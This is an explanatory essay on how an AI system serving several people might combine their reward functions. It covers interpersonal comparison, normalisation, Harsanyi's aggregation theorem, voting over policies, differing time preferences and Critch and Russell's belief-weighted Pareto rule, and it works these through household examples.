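In the house example, suppose Ben's and Chen's units count equally, and a unit of Ana's reward may count for anything between half and twice as much as one of theirs. If w is Ana's weight, π3 scores w + 16 and π0 scores 2w + 4, so π3 is ahead when w is below 12. π1 scores 3w + 6, so π3 is ahead of it when w is below 5. Both limits are well above 2, the most w can be, so π3 beats both policies even though Ana objects. π2 scores 9w + 5.5, so π3 is ahead of it only when w is below about 1.31. Since w could be above or below that, the designers cannot rank π2 and π3 without knowing more.

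The less they know about Ana's weight, the fewer rankings they get:

| Ana's weight | Rankings that hold for every possible weight |
|---|---|
| exactly 1 | π3 over π2 over π1 over π0 |
| between 1/2 and 2 | π2 and π3 over π1, and π1 over π0 |
| between 1/10 and 10 | π2 over π1 over π0, and π3 over π0 |
| between 1/20 and 20 | π1 and π2 over π0 |
| any positive number | π1 and π2 over π0 |

The last row matches the result of the unanimity test. The two always match when W contains every combination of positive weights, meaning that nothing is known about the weights except that they are positive. If a change hurts even one person, a large enough weight on that person makes the sum negative, so only changes that hurt nobody and help somebody are certain to pass.

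I find this the most useful way to see what the test leaves out. A designer who insists on unanimity because comparisons are uncertain is treating it as possible that one unit of Ana's reward matters more than a million of Ben's. Hardly anyone believes that about a housemate. (She may still have a good reason to insist on unanimity, such as a belief that Ana has a right to refuse, but that reason has nothing to do with measurement.)

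One drawback of the method is that somebody must choose the bounds, and a designer who wants π3 has a motive to keep them narrow. The method also assumes that weighted gains are the right thing to add up, which a person who cares mainly about the worst-off would dispute however good the weights were. In a later variant, Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, let a person's influence differ between decisions, so that someone who feels more strongly about a choice has a larger say in it.

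### Giving everyone the same range

Programmers usually want a single answer, and they often get one by normalising. In range normalisation, each person's worst policy scores 0 and best policy scores 1:

J̃ᵢ(π) = (Jᵢ(π) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The designers then add the results. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Multiplying Ana's rewards by 10 no longer has any effect, because it also multiplies her range by 10. In the house, Ana's returns span 8 units and the other two people's returns span 6 each. The normalised sums are 0.13 for π0, 0.58 for π1, 1.25 for π2 and 2 for π3, so π3 wins.

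Suppose a fifth policy is added, with returns of 2 for Ana and −50 each for Ben and Chen. All three like it less than π1, but it stretches Ben's and Chen's ranges from 6 to 58 and leaves Ana's at 8. One unit of Ana's reward, which used to count for three quarters of a unit of theirs, now counts for more than seven units. The sum for π2 rises to 2.82, while π3 stays at 2, behind even π1 at 2.08. Whoever controls the list of options can therefore change the decision by adding one that nobody wants. The unanimous verdicts among the original four policies don't change.

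This is the violation of independence that Arrow's theorem leads us to expect. Baccelli argues that it also shows how relative utilitarianism compares people. The rule treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone, which he regards as an interpersonal comparison made using other options. The same goes for rules that count how many options a person ranks below a given one, including the volume-based voting over policies that Alamdari and colleagues propose. Relative utilitarianism is often cited as proof that a group can rank its options without interpersonal comparisons, and Baccelli accepts this in a narrow sense.

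*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) proposes a measure that takes each person's range only over Pareto optimal options, which is one way to block the trick with the fifth policy. The fifth policy is not Pareto optimal, so adding it would change nothing. However, a policy with returns of 9.5, −50 and −50 is Pareto optimal, because no other policy gives Ana as much, and adding it would again put π2 ahead of π3.

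The economists Dhillon and Mertens, whose approach the same paper describes, instead take the range over a "universal" set that includes the best and worst that could happen to each person. Additions to the menu then have no effect, but somebody has to decide what the universal set contains. If it includes every policy the household system could physically carry out, Chen's worst case may be a house full of smoke, which is far worse for Chen than for the others because of the asthma. This widens Chen's range, so Chen's everyday comforts count for less than theirs. It seems perverse that a person should have less influence over the grocery budget because they are easier to harm.

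Variance normalisation divides each person's returns by their standard deviation across the options, so a single extreme policy need not set the whole scale. In the house example, π3 still wins among the original four policies, and π2 still wins once the policy with returns of 2, −50 and −50 is added. But listing the same policy twice can change the standard deviations, though not the ranges, so the designers would have to decide how often to count each policy.

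Dividing a reward function by its standard deviation is familiar from language-model training, where it has a much smaller effect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* points out that, for a single reward function, this amounts to rescaling a temperature parameter. When the operation is applied separately to three people's reward functions, it determines how much each person's reward counts relative to the others'.

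### Can anyone make the comparison?

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that introspection gives nobody access to another person's satisfactions, so comparing different people's satisfactions is a value judgement without scientific content. Rothbard writes in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Robbins restored Pareto's unanimity rule as the test for any claim in welfare economics. Robbins didn't want economists to stop making value judgements, and Pivato notes that he gave such judgements an important role in economics.

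John Harsanyi thought people compare lives by imagining themselves in each other's place. To compare Ana's life under π3 with Chen's under π0, an observer asks which she would rather live, taking on that person's tastes and history as well as their circumstances. Economists call a ranking of these combinations of person and situation an extended preference. If all observers had the same ranking, it would supply a common scale. Harsanyi expected them to agree because he thought the same general laws explain how everyone's tastes arise, and an observer could include those causes in the description of each life. John Broome objected that what causes a preference is different from what the preference is about. Two observers may know exactly how Ana came to love a quiet house and still disagree about whether they would rather be her.

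Pivato defends a more modest view. People already choose between future selves with different minds, for example when they decide whether to start therapy or take an addictive drug, and they remember having been happier or less happy in the past. If they can compare those minds, he argues, they can probably compare some other people's too. That last step is the weakest, because Ana remembers being nineteen but has never been Chen. Still, he needs only rough comparisons, and his examples are hard to dispute. A healthy, safe person with healthy, safe friends, for instance, is better off than someone suffering in a concentration camp. The economist Ng (1997) likewise thought economists had gone too far in avoiding subjective concepts and should compare people's happiness when a problem requires it.

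In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) used the difficulty of comparing people to argue against the theory that a person is well off to the extent that the world is as she prefers, however she feels about it. He argued that if preferences are only rankings, there are at most three positions to compare: a person's top option, her bottom option and everything in between. If preferences are cardinal, the only way to compare them is range normalisation, which he called the zero-one rule and considered unfair. He concluded that the theory of welfare was wrong. He did not see our everyday comparisons as a problem for his argument, because he doubted that they were comparisons of preference satisfaction.

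Weintraub, in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that Hausman had not shown that the zero-one rule is the only one available. She added that if a theory of welfare should be rejected for giving no ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would have to be rejected too.

A recent proposal by Caradonna and Raines (2026) in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* supports the first part of her reply. They call people's utilities comparable when some change in the world can serve as a common unit, so that each additional unit adds the same amount to everyone's utility. For preferences between gambles, the unit can be a small shift of probability from one option to another, as long as everyone welcomes the shift.

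In the house, a shift from π0 to π1 qualifies as a unit. A complete shift raises each person's return by 1, so the units already match and π3 has the largest sum. If Ana's rewards were 10 times larger, her gain from the shift would also be 10 times larger, and dividing her rewards by that gain would restore the original numbers. The housemates can thus use a change they all prefer to settle their disagreements. But they could instead choose some extra grocery money as the unit. If that money would add 0.5 to Ana's return and 1 to each of the others', Ana's weight would be 2 and π2 would have the largest weighted sum.

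Caradonna and Raines recognise that several units may be available and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral argument. Range normalisation is one such choice, as are Harsanyi's weighted sums and the product of people's gains. They do not claim that their numbers reflect what anyone feels. Their account explains what it could consistently mean to compare learned reward functions, but it leaves open which comparison the designers should make.

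Hausman's argument applies most directly to reward functions that record wants. If the functions record welfare, the designers can also use what people know about illness, sleep and pain. Suppose Chen's function scores a night of severe asthma at −3 and Ana's scores missing her favourite dinner at −1. Anyone who accepts that the asthma is at least as bad as the missed dinner must count a unit of Ana's reward as at most three of Chen's. If Ben's units count the same as Chen's, Ana's weight is at most 3, which is below 5, so a weighted sum ranks π3 above both π0 and π1. To rank π3 against π2, the designers would need a comparison precise enough to show whether Ana's weight is above or below 1.31.

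## From unanimity to a full ranking: how the aggregation rule matters

Suppose the designers have settled how the housemates' rewards compare, so that a unit of return means the same for Ana, Ben and Chen. They still need an aggregation rule, which ranks the policies using the three returns from each. The rule could use the sum of the returns, the lowest return or the product.

| Rule | π0 | π1 | π2 | π3 | Ranking, best first |
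|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 9 | 14.5 | 17 | π3, π2, π1, π0 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | π1, π2, π0, π3 |
| Product | 8 | 27 | 67.5 | 64 | π2, π3, π1, π0 |

Each rule has a different winner, but all three put π1 and π2 above π0, the only two comparisons on which the housemates agree. The order of the other four pairs depends on the rule, and on each of them one rule disagrees with the other two.

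The rules also differ in whether they satisfy the strong form of the Pareto principle or only the weak form. If Chen's return under π2 were 3 instead of 2.5, the strong form would rank π2 above π1, as would the sum and the product. The minimum rule satisfies only the weak form, and it would rank the policies equally because the lowest return would be 3 under both. A common fix is to break such ties by comparing the returns of the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards. π2 would then rank higher because of Ana's return of 9.

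A sum respects the strong form only if everyone has a positive weight. If Ana's weight is zero, her gains don't change the sum. The product fails more easily. If Chen's return is 0 under two policies, both products are 0, even if one policy is much better for Ana and Ben. With negative returns, the product can violate even the weak form. If returns go from −2, −2 and 3 to −1, −1 and 4, everyone gains, but the product falls from 12 to 4. Virtual bargaining avoids negative numbers by excluding any policy that leaves someone below the baseline.

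### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Many rules respect unanimity, so unanimity alone is no reason to prefer one of them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for a weighted sum by considering gambles as well as certain outcomes. His theorem has these premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility. That is, each outcome has a number, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
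2. The group ranking also follows expected utility.
3. Everyone uses the same probabilities, which fails when people disagree about the facts.
4. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranks them equally.

It follows that the group's value for any policy is a weighted sum of individual values, plus a constant:

W(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π) + c

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. To adapt it to the house, suppose the system could give Ana a study, Ben a workshop, both or neither, and each of them cares only about their own room. Compare two ways of using a coin:

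- Heads, both get their rooms. Tails, neither does.
- Heads, only Ana gets her room. Tails, only Ben gets his.

Either way, Ana has an even chance of a study and Ben has an even chance of a workshop. Both are indifferent, so by premise 4 the group must be indifferent too. Since the group values a gamble at its average,

½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(study only) + ½W(workshop only)

If we set W(neither) to 0, then W(both) = W(study only) + W(workshop only), so the value of helping both people is the value of helping Ana plus the value of helping Ben.

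The other step connects these group values to people's own scales. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a small study for certain and a 60 per cent chance of a large one. Ben is unaffected, so the group must be indifferent too. It therefore values the small study at 60 per cent of the large one, as Ana does. The same reasoning applies to anything else Ana might get, so the group's values for her outcomes are her utilities multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

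Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. For example, a person who cares about equality might prefer the coin toss that gives rooms to both housemates or neither, because it can't leave only one of them with a room, and that person would have to reject premise 4.

The proof assumes that Ana's and Ben's outcomes can vary separately. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on such an assumption, which he stated only in 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also reports a mistake in the original proof and lists several later ones. Economists have since proved the theorem without assuming that outcomes can vary separately, but then the weights may not be unique.

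This matters in a shared house, where warming Ana's room may warm Ben's. When the only options are the four original policies and gambles between them, any two different gambles differ in return for at least one of the three people. Premise 4 then never applies, and any group ranking that follows expected utility counts as a weighted sum. One such ranking gives everyone a weight of −1 and puts π0 first. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) point out in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* that indifference conditions allow negative weights for this reason. To rule out negative weights, the designers must also require the group to follow unanimous strict preferences. The strong form of the principle makes every weight positive.

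### What the theorem rules out and what it leaves open

With positive weights, the theorem rules out π1, which the minimum rule selects. π1 beats π2 only if Chen's weight is more than 12 times Ana's, and it beats π3 only if Ana's weight is more than two and a half times Ben's and Chen's combined. No positive weights meet both conditions.

The minimum rule breaks premise 2. The coin toss between π2 and π3, with its returns of 5, 5.5 and 5.25, has a minimum of 5. The rule therefore ranks π1 above both π2 and π3 but below a coin toss between them. Under expected utility, a gamble can't be better than every one of its outcomes. The product has the same problem, since it rates the coin toss at about 144 and neither policy above 67.5. (Both calculations apply the rule to people's prospects before the coin lands. Applying it afterwards gives different results.)

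A defender of these rules can reply that tossing a coin is fairer than giving one side what it wants. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen doubted whether a ranking meant to represent the overall good should satisfy expected utility theory. That doubt is reasonable, but a group that prefers a coin toss to either result will have a reason to toss again once the coin has landed.

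The premises don't fix the weights. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof, Ana's weight is the value the group assigns to an outcome in which she gets the best thing on her scale and everyone else gets the worst on theirs. The designers have to make that judgement by comparing people, and the ranking of π2 and π3 depends on it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. This puts everyone on a common scale, but the designers can use it only if they can compare different people's levels of welfare.

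Economists have extended the theorem by relaxing its assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group ranking that only nearly respects unanimity is still approximately a weighted sum. Kurata and Nakamura represent an undecided person with several utility functions, and the person ranks one option at least as high as another only when all the functions do.

Suppose Ana and Ben prefer a new policy to the old one, and Chen can't compare them. The Pareto principle then yields no verdict, although nobody thinks the old policy is at least as good as the new one. Kurata and Nakamura require that, in such cases, the group ranking also not place the old policy at least as high as the new one. They prove that the group's set of utility functions must then include a weighted sum for every way of picking one utility function per person. Designers therefore can't drop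 one of Chen's functions just because the decision would be easier without it.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

π3 has a sum of 17, which is easy to read as the largest total welfare. Sen objected to this reading of Harsanyi's theorem. The utilities in the theorem come from preferences between gambles, and he saw no reason why they should measure how well off people are.

Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious. For each of them, a life at welfare level 25 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. An expected utility scale must then put 25 halfway between 0 and 100, for example by taking square roots, which gives utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Compare a policy that puts both people at 25 with one that puts Ana at 100 and Ben at 0. The utilities add up to 10 either way, so with equal weights the group is indifferent, although total welfare is 50 under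 the first policy and 100 under the second. Adding these utilities therefore gives priority to people who are worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Sen was right about this, and that the theorem instead links the correct attitude to inequality with the correct attitude to risk.

The economist John Weymark developed the objection further in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He describes its basis as the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, meaning that it starts from rankings alone, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion needs a scale with meaningful distances. In the example, squaring everyone's utilities gives 0, 25 and 100 again, which keeps the outcomes in the same order. The group's ranking can no longer be found by adding the new numbers, even though nobody's preferences have changed. On this view, the addition in Harsanyi's formula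 comes from a convenient way of writing preferences down.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to close the gap. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up welfare, and they assume the observer can extend this ranking to gambles and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. If people's preferences vary enough, the observer's welfare numbers must be expected utilities. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then use a weighted sum of those numbers, though perhaps with unequal weights.

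The proof answers Sen's objection only if the observer's ranking can be extended in this way. It can't be extended if cautious people value gambles by the square root of welfare, as in the example. A critic who thinks such caution is reasonable will therefore reject the assumption.

Greaves instead argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no exact scale. People could say that one life was better for Ana than another, but not how much better. Expected utility is then one reasonable way to make the idea exact, and there is no hidden quantity that the sum fails to measure. This argument is persuasive where nothing else determines how much better one life is than another. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list other methods, including one from health economics that estimates how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. If the designers measured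 Chen's asthma this way, they would have an independent scale, which might not match the scale fitted to Chen's choices under risk.

The sum of 17 therefore supports π3 if the designers accept Harsanyi's premises and equal weights, but it doesn't show that π3 produces the most welfare.

### Voting over policies

To avoid adding rewards, Alamdari and colleagues have people vote over policies. A system can follow infinitely many policies, so nobody can list them in order. The researchers therefore treat each policy as a point in space, whose coordinates are how often the system will be in each state and take each action there. The points for all possible policies fill a solid body with flat sides, called the state-action occupancy polytope. To find how highly Ana ranks a policy, the designers measure what share of the polytope's volume consists of policies she likes less.

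Suppose the system cooks one of three dishes every evening, and each of three housemates, Ana, Ben and Chen, likes a different one. A policy divides the evenings among the dishes, and all the possible divisions form a triangle. The policies that give Ana's dish more than a third of the evenings form a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area, so Ana ranks an equal split above 5/9 of all policies. The same is true of Ben and Chen. If Ben's rewards were twice as large, a system that maximized the sum of rewards would serve Ben's dish every evening, but the areas would not change.

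Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting rules to these volumes:

- **Borda count** adds up the shares. In the kitchen it selects the equal split, with a score of 5/3, against 1 for serving one person's dish every night.
- **The quantile rule** makes the lowest share as high as possible. Some policy always gives every person a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are.
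- **Approval** counts the people who place a policy above some chosen share of all policies. In its strictest form, plurality, people approve only their very best policy, so the winner may ignore almost everyone.
- **The proportional veto core** lets a fraction of the people block roughly the same fraction of policies. Ana is a third of the household and can block any policy that serves her dish on less than about 18 per cent of evenings.

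Borda count satisfies the strong form of the Pareto principle, because any gain raises someone's share and therefore the total. The quantile rule, like the minimum, satisfies only the weak form. Approval can violate even the weak form, because two policies that everyone approves of are tied even if everyone prefers one of them. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a final step that picks the tied policy with the largest total return, which makes the result Pareto optimal.

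The researchers tested the rules in a simulation in which a system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards were on different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 when the system maximised the sum of rewards and 0.29 when it protected the worst-off, but about 0.02 under Borda count and the quantile rule.

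These results show how poorly sums work when the scales are arbitrary. The researchers drew the scales at random and measured inequality after rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range, so by design a larger number did not mean a greater need. If Ben's rewards were larger because accidents really hurt him more, there would have been a reason to favour him.

Volumes also depend on how the designers describe the system's actions. Suppose they list Ana's dish twice, once for each brand of pasta, and she likes both equally. The space of policies now has an extra dimension, and more of its volume lies where Ana eats well. The equal split falls from 56 per cent to 26 per cent in her ranking and rises to 70 per cent in Ben's and Chen's. Under the quantile rule, the system now serves her dish on about 53 per cent of evenings instead of a third, even though everyone's preferences and the meals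 the kitchen can cook are the same as before.

Some of the rules are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can come close to the plurality winner in every case, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In their simulation, with 243 states and up to ten people, estimating the volumes took up to two hours, and every rule then ran in under ten minutes.

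### Procedures that overturn a unanimous preference

A group may not apply a rule to all the options at once. Suppose the housemates rank four plans for the garden as follows:

| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | b | c | d | a |
| Ben | c | d | a | b |
| Chen | a | b | c | d |

They vote on two plans at a time, and the winner goes on to the next vote. Plan b beats c with Ana's and Chen's votes. Plan a then beats b with Ben's and Chen's, and d beats a with Ana's and Ben's. The system plants the garden in plan d, although all three prefer c to d.

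Every vote followed the majority, but c dropped out in the first round and never faced d. If the housemates start with a against b, then put the winner against d, and that winner against c, they end up with c. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide whether the group adopts a plan that everyone likes less than another. As a simple safeguard, the group can compare the winner with all the discarded plans and switch if everyone prefers one of them. This would replace d with c, though a majority would still prefer b to c.

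Voting on principles or criteria first can also overturn a unanimous preference. This happened when the judges' votes on separate legal conditions reversed a verdict they all supported. Requiring a larger majority would have prevented that reversal, but Nehring proved that this remedy works only for particularly simple decision rules.

Suppose the housemates agree to replace the boiler if the new one meets at least two of four criteria: safer, cheaper, quieter and greener. Ana thinks it is safer and cheaper, Ben thinks it is safer and quieter, and Chen thinks it is safer and greener, so all three conclude they should buy it. But if the system takes a majority vote on each criterion, only "safer" passes, and the system keeps the old boiler. Requiring a unanimous vote on each criterion gives the same result.

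The designers could instead accept a criterion when just one person does. That fixes this case but creates the opposite error. Suppose Ana thinks the boiler is better only on safety, Ben only on price and Chen only on noise, and nobody wants to buy it. The system would still accept all three criteria and buy the boiler.

The same thing can happen when an AI developer asks people to vote on principles and then has a system apply the winning ones. Checking the final decision against people's own conclusions would reveal the conflict. Whether to trust the decision or people's conclusions then depends on whose affairs the decision concerns, as with the trustees of the child's fund.

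### When people discount the future differently

All the returns so far use the same discount factor, γ, for everybody, but real housemates may discount the future differently. If Ana is moving out in the spring and Ben owns the house, Ben has more reason to care about the state of the roof in ten years. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) showed that such differences cause problems for Harsanyi's weighted sum.

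His example is an agent that must choose between work and play each day. A day of play earns 0.5 and a day of work earns 0.3. The play objective has a discount factor of 0.5, so each day of delay halves the value of play. The work objective has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
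| Play two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and again prefers to put work off for a day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans, even though on every day the total for constant work is three times the total for constant play.

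The same thing can happen if the two objectives belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot. Pitis proved that no way of combining them meets all of these conditions when people's discount factors can differ:

- The individual and combined preferences follow expected utility.
- What the system prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the system.
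- Everyone's preferences have some influence, whatever those preferences are.
- The system's preferences depend only on the current state, and not on how it got there. Researchers call such preferences Markovian.

To see why, suppose Ana's weight is w₁ and Ben's is w₂. Today, the system gives their returns from tomorrow onwards weights of w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. Tomorrow, if it keeps no record of the past, it will give those same returns weights of w₁ and w₂. The two sets of weights always give the same ranking only if they are in the same proportion, which requires γ₁ and γ₂ to be equal.

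Pitis proposes dropping the last condition and letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, the system multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play followed by constant work is now worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. The system needs to remember only one extra number for each objective rather than its whole history.

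Consistency puts the less patient person at a disadvantage. After ten days, the weight of play has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of the weight of work. If Ana were the impatient one, she would have almost no say in how the system ran the house in the third week, even if she still lived there and cared as much as ever about each day as it came. The first day's plan would also continue to bind people whose preferences had changed.

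Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which pulls the weights part of the way back towards current preferences at each step. A parameter η controls how much of the past they keep. He tested it on an agent that gradually stops wanting daily play and comes to value an occasional day off:

| η | What the agent does | Value of the plan on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |
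| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0 | plays for five days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |

With η at 0.9, the original plan keeps 97 per cent of its value and the agent still gets its days off later. The compromise works well in this example, but the designers have to choose η, which determines how long earlier preferences continue to govern decisions. Pitis also leaves open how to set the system's own discount factor, which he calls a normative question. If there were one correct attitude to time, the designers could remove the conflict by giving everyone the same discount factor, but this would override the preferences of anyone who disagreed with it.

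## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The expected returns for Ana, Ben and Chen all used the same probabilities, but real people disagree about facts as well as about what they want. A policy can look better to each person by their own beliefs, even though no single set of beliefs would make it better for everyone. Whether it passes the unanimity test depends on whose beliefs the designers use to calculate the returns.

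### A bet over a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a simple example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. The robot could cut the cake in half or give all of it to whoever guessed the colour correctly.

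| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Total if red | Total if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Bet | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 30 | 30 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but no single probability of red, p, gives both of them a return above 20. Alice's return from the bet is 30p, which is more than 20 only if p is above 2/3. Bob's is 30(1 − p), which is more than 20 only if p is below 1/3.

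If p lies between 1/3 and 2/3, Alice and Bob both do better by sharing, but the unanimity test favours the bet. A robot that considers the colour a toss-up and scores both policies with its own probabilities finds that the bet is worth 15 to each of them and sharing is worth 20. If it instead uses Alice's beliefs for Alice and Bob's for Bob, it finds that both prefer the bet.

If a unit of value counts the same for both people, the bet also lowers the total value. It produces 30 whoever wins, while sharing produces 40, because the first half of a cake is worth more to each person than the second. If half a cake were worth only 15, the total would be 30 either way, and the bet would only move cake from the person who guessed wrong to the person who guessed right.

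### Tastes, beliefs and cancelling disagreements

Most trade depends on differences between people, so we need a reason to be more suspicious of differences in beliefs than of differences in tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) compare two trades in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, the other likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet their dollars on it.

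The same equations describe both trades, but a taste for apples can't be mistaken, whereas Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. The fruit trade leaves each person with the fruit they like, while the oil trade leaves one person with two dollars and the other with nothing.

Mongin, whose argument about conflicting reasons covers these cases too, showed how to construct them in general. Take two outcomes, c and c′, and suppose that Alice prefers c and Bob prefers c′. Then take an event E that Alice thinks more likely than not and Bob thinks less likely than not. Policy A leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, and policy B does the reverse. Each person's expected gain from choosing A over B is

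(2P(E) − 1) · (U(c) − U(c′))

Alice and Bob disagree about both the facts and what they want, yet the product is positive for each of them, because both factors are positive for Alice and both are negative for Bob.

The disagreement about facts can be much milder. Suppose Alice puts the probability of red at 80 per cent and Bob at 70, so both expect a red cake. They also agree that a die is fair and independent of the cake. The event "the cake is red and the die shows four or less" then has a probability of about 53 per cent for Alice and 47 per cent for Bob, which is enough for the construction to work. Mongin proved that, in the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, any difference in probabilities produces infinitely many such cases if people's tastes also conflict somewhere.

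A group can even agree on its decision procedure because its members hold conflicting beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which some voters favour an amendment, others oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two thirds of all voters are on its side. Everyone supports a two-thirds rule because everyone expects to win under it. AI developers who ask users to choose a voting rule for a shared system could get the same kind of agreement.

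### Why the group can't have beliefs of its own

When people's beliefs differ, the robot cannot respect every unanimous preference by forming a joint opinion about the colour of the cake and a joint set of values, then maximising expected utility as a rational individual would. The economists Hylland and Zeckhauser showed this in 1979, and Mongin proved a more general version in 1995.

Suppose the robot has a biscuit that only Alice wants. It can either give her the biscuit if the cake is red or give it to her if a fair coin lands heads. Alice prefers the cake condition, and Bob doesn't mind. Under the strict part of the Pareto principle, the group must agree with Alice, so it must consider red more likely than heads. Now suppose the robot has an apple that only Bob wants and offers it on the same two conditions. Bob prefers the coin, so the group must consider red less likely than heads.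 If we replace the coin with devices that have other known odds, the biscuit case requires the group's probability of red to be 90 per cent, and the apple case requires it to be 10 per cent.

The weak form of the principle doesn't apply to the biscuit or the apple, because in each case one person is indifferent. It avoids the contradiction, but Mongin proved that it leads to a kind of dictatorship, in which the group adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

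According to Mongin, most writers respond by keeping the rules of rational choice for the group and giving up the Pareto principle. He pointed out that this needs further argument, since it isn't obvious that a group should obey the same rules as a person. His own objection to spurious unanimity doesn't assume that it should.

Economists of the "ex post" school, such as Peter Hammond, apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, after the uncertainty has gone. The group's utility depends on how everyone fares, and the group uses its own probabilities to compare policies. If the group counts Alice and Bob equally, it chooses to share the cake. Mongin complained that these economists don't explain where the group's probabilities should come from. He also saw force in the objection, made by John Broome and others, that outcomes are never really final. Half a cake is a gamble if Bob might have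 an allergy, and people may disagree about how likely that is.

### Giving influence to whoever predicts best

Critch and Russell keep the Pareto principle but give up the idea that the robot should have a single belief about the cake. Their robot calculates Alice's return using her beliefs and Bob's return using his. They assume that Alice and Bob choose the robot's policy before it acts, know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

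They proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights, w_A and w_B, such that after any series of observations o the robot chooses the action that maximises

w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[U_B]

P_A(o) is the probability, under Alice's beliefs, of what the robot has observed, given the actions it took. E_A[U_A] is Alice's expected utility under her own beliefs, updated on those observations. Bob's terms are defined the same way. As observations come in, the robot gives more weight to the person who predicted them better.

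In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and the robot sees that the cake is red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. The robot therefore gives the cake to Alice, but it would give it to Bob if the cake were green.

A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half, and above 2/3 it gives Alice the whole cake. Even at the two boundaries, where the robot can switch between tied options, at least one person expects no more than 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) would always be equal, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed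 weights.

Small disagreements need not lead to a bet straight away. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them and the robot would go on sharing. But the effect of a small disagreement can build up over time. Suppose Ana expects the solar panels to cover the household's needs on 60 per cent of days, and Ben expects 50 per cent. If the true figure over a year is 60 per cent, Ana's weight grows about 1,500-fold relative to Ben's.

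The case for this rule is that the parties would agree to it. Critch argues that anyone who designs a policy without shifting weights passes up a deal that both sides would prefer. Critch and Russell suggest that such deals could make shared systems more attractive, from an office assistant controlled by a team to a security system owned by several countries. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell also built a simple agent of this kind to study how it settles bets.

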